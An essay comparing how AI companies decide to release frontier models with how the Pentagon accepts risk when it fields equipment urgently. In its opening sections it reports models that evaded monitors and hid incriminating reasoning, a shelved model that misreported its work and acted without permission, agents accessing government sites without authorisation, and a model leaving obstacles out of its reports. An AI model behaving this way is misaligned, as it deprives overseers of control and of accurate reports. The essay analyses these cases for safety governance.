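OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting on 3 September. Selected organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Semafor compared this restriction with the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos, and reported that it would give businesses time to fix their weaknesses.

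Letting defenders go first makes sense because they need time to repair flaws before attackers find them. But a stage that lasts only a few days will reveal only common and obvious faults. OpenAI already knew of a less obvious one. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

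OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it on 28 September. The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

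OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, but it withheld GPT-6.1 after a bad result. One of the two reasons was deception, which OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat as grounds for blocking a release. The decision also inconvenienced customers fairly little, since they still had GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 arrived two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have.

A week before it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that training had recently resumed, with the models cut off from the internet. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra, released that day, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely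 to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI released the model with this behaviour, which may be a milder form of the dishonesty that led it to shelve GPT-6.1.

Anthropic tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily halted some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

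Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models but had continued to update existing ones in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

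Delaying pretraining gives staff more time to prepare for testing the finished model, though it doesn't lengthen the tests themselves. A six-week delay may also hold back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025. METR, a non-profit that Anthropic had invited to review its data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

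### A commander's need and a competitor's release

An AI company can shorten its tests without having to document an urgent need and get it validated, as a combat commander must. The 2025 press reports linked OpenAI's shorter tests to its competition with Google, Meta and xAI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom".

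Delaying better AI could also lead to deaths. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing the whole field by a year could be deadly, but that is little reason to hurry any one release. Users already had GPT-6, so by the cost-of-delay formula, releasing GPT-6.1 sooner would have gained only its improvement over GPT-6. A company could also give medical researchers early access while everyone else waited, as OpenAI did with some cyber defenders.

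Longer tests are also easier to arrange under competition than in combat. Insurgents in Iraq would have planted bombs however long the Pentagon tested its trucks. AI companies hurry partly because their rivals do, so all of them could test for longer, with little loss to any, if they agreed to it or the law required it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for such a law, including mandatory testing. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. Its wait is probably shorter because a company acting alone fears losing ground to rivals that don't wait.

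An American law would not bind companies in China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. A six-month lead leaves enough time to test a finished model for six weeks, whoever is right about a pause of years.

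Investors are another source of pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But investors may not punish every delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though the rise may have had other causes.

Some of the companies' employees want them to slow down. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies doubted whether their newest models were safe to release. Some thought engineers could solve the problems, while others wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. By contrast, the people closest to the danger had asked for faster delivery of the mine-resistant trucks.

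## Who formally accepts the remaining risk

A general or a civilian of similar rank had to sign to accept the risk from known faults before an American army unit could receive equipment that had not passed the normal tests. In the United States, an AI company can release a model without a signature from its users or anyone else outside the company. But a general can accept the risk only from faults that someone has found, and nobody signs on behalf of the civilians who live near the fighting.

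### How the Pentagon grades a hazard

Under the Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, a larger risk needs a more senior signatory. Engineers begin by choosing a severity for each hazard. In the original text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), an accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical accident could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Engineers then choose a probability and look up the risk level:

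| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Pentagon policy that accompanied the standard, a programme manager may accept a low or medium risk. Only a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, may accept a serious one, and only the service's senior acquisition official may accept a high one.

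For serious and high risks, a command or agency representing the troops who will use the system must also formally agree. It must act at the same level of seniority as the official accepting the risk, so a junior officer doesn't have to object to a general's decision.

The current version of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a revision known as Change 1. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement, still referred to the standard in May 2026. The 2012 text identifies the users' representative through JCIDS, the requirements process that Hegseth abolished in 2025. Unless later rules have replaced that reference, it is no longer clear who represents the troops.

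### A rollover on the matrix

The MRAP's tendency to roll over shows how much the result depends on judgement. The Pentagon bought most of the trucks before this edition of the standard existed, so this is a retrospective example. Severity is easy to choose because rollovers killed people, but probability is harder because the standard describes each level both for a single item and for a whole fleet.

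By Rice's count, 21 rollovers killed Americans in almost six years, and the Pentagon bought 27,740 MRAPs. That is about one fatal rollover for every 1,300 trucks. The risk to a single truck therefore best fits the description "unlikely, but possible", which makes the probability remote and the risk serious. Across the fleet, though, there was a fatal rollover every three or four months on average. That best fits "will occur several times", so the probability is occasional and the risk is high.

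So either a programme executive officer or the service's senior acquisition official could accept the risk of the same accidents, depending on which description the engineers used. The fleet description makes more sense because whichever official accepts the risk does so for every crew.

The risk levels are also broad. If electronic stability control had prevented half of the fatal rollovers, about ten would still have happened, and the risk would still have been rated high. A manager who looked only at the level would have seen no benefit, even though the device would have saved perhaps 16 lives.

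The standard is more helpful on how to reduce a risk. It ranks the methods by how well they usually work:

1. Choose a design that removes the hazard.
2. Change the design to make an accident rarer or less harmful.
3. Add a device that interrupts the accident.
4. Warn the operator.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Programmes should avoid relying on the last method alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. The military's early response to MRAP rollovers was mostly training, and the Army began fitting stability control only in late 2014. Starting with training was right because instructors could begin at once, but an official applying this standard would have had good reason to ask for stability control much sooner.

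This process covers only known hazards. If nobody has tested a jammer beside a radio, interference won't be on the list, and troops can face a risk that no official has accepted, even if the paperwork is complete. The 2012 edition added an analysis of hazards that arise between systems, but a programme has to do it only if its contract requires it. If accident reports later show that a known hazard is worse than engineers thought, an official has to accept the revised risk.

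### What a general signed for

Materiel release is the U.S. Army's decision to hand equipment to troops. *AR 700–142* (2013), a regulation the Army has since replaced, described several kinds. A full release certified that the equipment was safe, met its requirements and could be maintained. A conditional release allowed listed shortfalls, each with a temporary workaround and a correction date. The programme had three years to correct all the shortfalls.

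An urgent release was for troops in a war zone or about to leave for one. It certified only that the equipment met minimum safety requirements and the basic performance aims of the request, and that the Army could support it. The Army had to limit the release to a stated quantity, place and use. It could not use an urgent release to catch up on a late schedule, meet a budget obligation or let units train early.

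Suppose a brigade in Afghanistan wanted a new sensor. A general in its chain of command could sign the request, and Army headquarters would validate it. A safety office then summarised the known hazards. The programme manager wrote to the commander who would receive the sensor, listing every known fault, safety hazard and limit on its use. A general or civilian equivalent signed the acceptance. A separate release authority then had to approve, usually the head of the Army Materiel Command organisation that would maintain the sensor. Neither the programme manager nor the commander who wanted the sensor could release it alone.

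The procedure was weaker when one unit replaced another. Urgently released equipment often stayed in the war zone, and the incoming unit took it over. The regulation did not treat the handover as a new release, so the incoming commander apparently didn't have to sign a new acceptance. The soldiers using the sensor in its third year might have had a commander who had never seen the list of faults. The Army did require a review of the safety assessment at least once a year and after any safety incident.

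Testers also had a smaller role in urgent releases than in full releases, which required an independent evaluation by the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The U.S. Army's guide to the procedure, *DA PAM 700–142* (2010), told testers and safety specialists to recommend further tests after an urgent release had been approved. The Army would run these deferred tests during fielding if enough equipment was available.

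The command also writes capabilities and limitations reports, which describe what quickly fielded equipment can and can't do, even if testers don't yet have enough evidence to judge it against every requirement. This can be more useful to a commander than a pass or a fail. The U.S. Army's *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* describes a newer approach in which testers begin by asking what leaders need to know and where they can accept risk.

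The Army had a faster process for software. A colonel could request an urgent release, and the Army aimed to respond within 72 hours and complete a full release within 12 months. Requests that concerned a safety problem or a function essential to the mission had to go through the stricter procedure, which required a general's acceptance.

### Giving the decision to the buyers

In 2026 the Army moved the power to release equipment to its portfolio acquisition executives, the officials responsible for delivering it. McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, presents this as giving the decision to the people accountable for the result. These executives can weigh safety, maintenance and schedule together, whereas a separate authority might delay equipment over paperwork without senior leaders knowing.

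A six-month pilot involved 26 programmes, including a control group that followed the old rules. The other programmes started with an empty list and added only the requirements their equipment needed, rather than arguing for removals from a long list. They also agreed with safety staff and testers at the outset on what evidence a release would require. One programme, for small drones launched from other vehicles or from the ground, delivered more than eight months sooner.

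That is a substantial gain, and a programme shouldn't have to write the same report twice. But McCallum, the Army's lead for materiel release, was describing a reform in his own field, and his evidence is about speed, workload and cooperation. He gives no figures for faults found after release, and six months would probably be too short to find many of them.

The reform also weakens the useful separation between delivering equipment and deciding whether to release it. An executive whose job is to deliver equipment has a reason to regard a doubtful test result as good enough. Under the 2013 rules, if testers objected and the release authority couldn't settle the matter, the dispute went to the head of Army Materiel Command. McCallum describes early agreements meant to prevent such disputes, but doesn't say who decides if testers still object at the end. The Army could keep the shorter paperwork,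 and most of the time it saves, while giving that decision to someone outside the portfolio.

### Signatures and consequences in the earlier cases

The MRAP programme manager knowingly accepted a risk, mainly to public money, by ordering 395 trucks before testing. The designers knew that the trucks would tend to roll over, but published accounts name no official who accepted that danger on behalf of the crews. They name no such official for Project Maven either.

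The information troops received varied. The operational test office told commanders which MRAPs were weaker against large bombs, but the carrier *George H. W. Bush* sailed before the office had reported on the ship's torpedo defences.

Officials seem to have had little to fear from a bad decision. After the Marine Corps mishandled the 2005 request for mine-resistant trucks, Gayl faced retaliation for complaining about the delay. A signature lets investigators establish who decided and what that person knew, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held responsible.

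Soldiers also have little recourse in court. Since *Feres v. United States* in 1950, they have generally been unable to sue the government for injuries from their service. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), manufacturers have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about. The last condition gives companies a good reason to put known faults in writing.

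### Who decides at an AI company

At the AI companies, executives accept the risk on everyone's behalf, under rules that the companies wrote and can change. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines a model's dangers and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who had to inform the board before going ahead. Google DeepMind's framework that year left the decision to internal governance bodies.

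OpenAI grades models by what they can do, and a model at the critical level needs stronger safeguards. The Pentagon grades hazards by how much harm they could cause and how likely that harm is, and it must involve the users' representative when the grade is higher. OpenAI's levels don't require the involvement of anyone who represents the people at risk.

But the Pentagon's matrix would not work well for AI without changes. Its top severity category starts at one death, so an accident that killed a million people would get the same severity rating as one that killed one person. The problem with the two descriptions of probability also becomes much larger, and a company that thought only about the typical user could greatly underrate the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a one in two million chance each year of contributing to a given user's death. For that user the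 accident is improbable, and the risk is medium. But with 500 million users, the chatbot would contribute to about 250 deaths a year, and the risk would be high.

Companies do publish known faults, as OpenAI did in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone can read the card, whereas the list of faults in an urgently released weapon may be secret. But no customer has to sign that they have understood it, and most ChatGPT users will probably never open it.

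The November 2026 agreements with outside evaluators bring OpenAI closer to the Pentagon's arrangement. Their protection of Apollo Research's unfavourable findings resembles the rule that bars the Secretary of Defense from editing the operational test office's report. However, Apollo only investigates and reports; it does not approve releases. Its access also depends on a contract with the company it examines, while the law sets the test office's duties.

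Some laws now put outside pressure on AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the state doesn't approve the model or decide how much risk is acceptable.

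The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with accepting risk. It is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Signatories must define in advance what level of systemic risk they consider acceptable, allow a safety margin, and hold a model back if it doesn't meet their criteria. In most cases they must also use independent outside evaluators. The company still sets the criteria and judges whether its model meets them, but it must justify both in reports to the EU's AI Office, which makes it harder to lower the standard quietly when a rival is about to release a model.

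The main differences are:

| | Urgently released Army equipment | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | A general or civilian equivalent for the unit, with a separate release authority until 2026 | Company executives, overseen by the board |
| Independence of testers | Outside the programme, but much of their work may come after release | Mostly company staff, with some outside evaluators under contract |
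| Written statement of known faults | Sent to the receiving commander | Published in a system card |
| Consent of those exposed | A commander accepts for the troops | Users can decline the product, but bystanders have no say |
| Power to stop | The receiving commander or the release authority | Executives or the board |
| Liability | Soldiers generally can't sue the government, and the manufacturer has a strong defence | People harmed can try to sue the developer, and California can penalise breaches of its disclosure law |

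### Whether the people at risk have a voice

Soldiers are represented in these decisions by their commander, who can refuse a truck if he or she judges its faults too serious, and will have to deal with the casualties if that judgement is wrong. The commander also knows what the troops would be driving without the truck, which is needed in the formula for the harm caused by delay.

But soldiers haven't consented to a risk just because someone representing them has accepted it. A private can't refuse to ride in an MRAP on the grounds that it might roll over, and the general who accepted that risk may seldom travel in one. The general also wants the mission to succeed and may accept a risk that the crew would not. ChatGPT users have more freedom because they can stop using it. That freedom protects them less when they don't know about a fault, as with the flattering GPT-4o update, which they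 received without asking for it.

People who never use an AI model have the weakest position. If a criminal uses one to break into a hospital's computers, the patients face a risk they had no chance to refuse, and they may get no benefit from the model. The AI company's executives can consider these people, but they also have to consider customers, investors and rivals.

Civilians in a war zone are in much the same position. MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to consider hazards to the public, and its definition of an accident covers any unintentional death, which could include that of a villager hit by a military truck. But a representative of the users gives the formal agreement on serious and high risks. Nobody had to agree on behalf of the Iraqi ambulance crews whose radios the jammers blocked, or the Somalis whom Maven's first version might have mistaken for fighters.

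Congress can speak for the American public to some extent, because it receives the operational test office's reports and is notified when the Secretary of Defense uses the special powers for urgent needs, but Iraqis and Somalis don't elect Congress. People outside the United States who are exposed to an American company's model have the same problem, unless their own government can regulate it, as the European Union does.

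Soldiers are therefore better represented than the AI-using public, but foreign civilians have little more say over a weapon than bystanders have over an AI model. Governments could narrow the gap for AI by copying the Pentagon's rule on high risks. Under such a rule, an outside body with access to the test results would have to agree before a company released a model with the most dangerous capabilities. That body could be slow or too close to the companies, and it would have to weigh the benefits that a delay would postpone. But it would not need to review every routine update, just as the Pentagon doesn't ask the users' representative to agree to every low risk.
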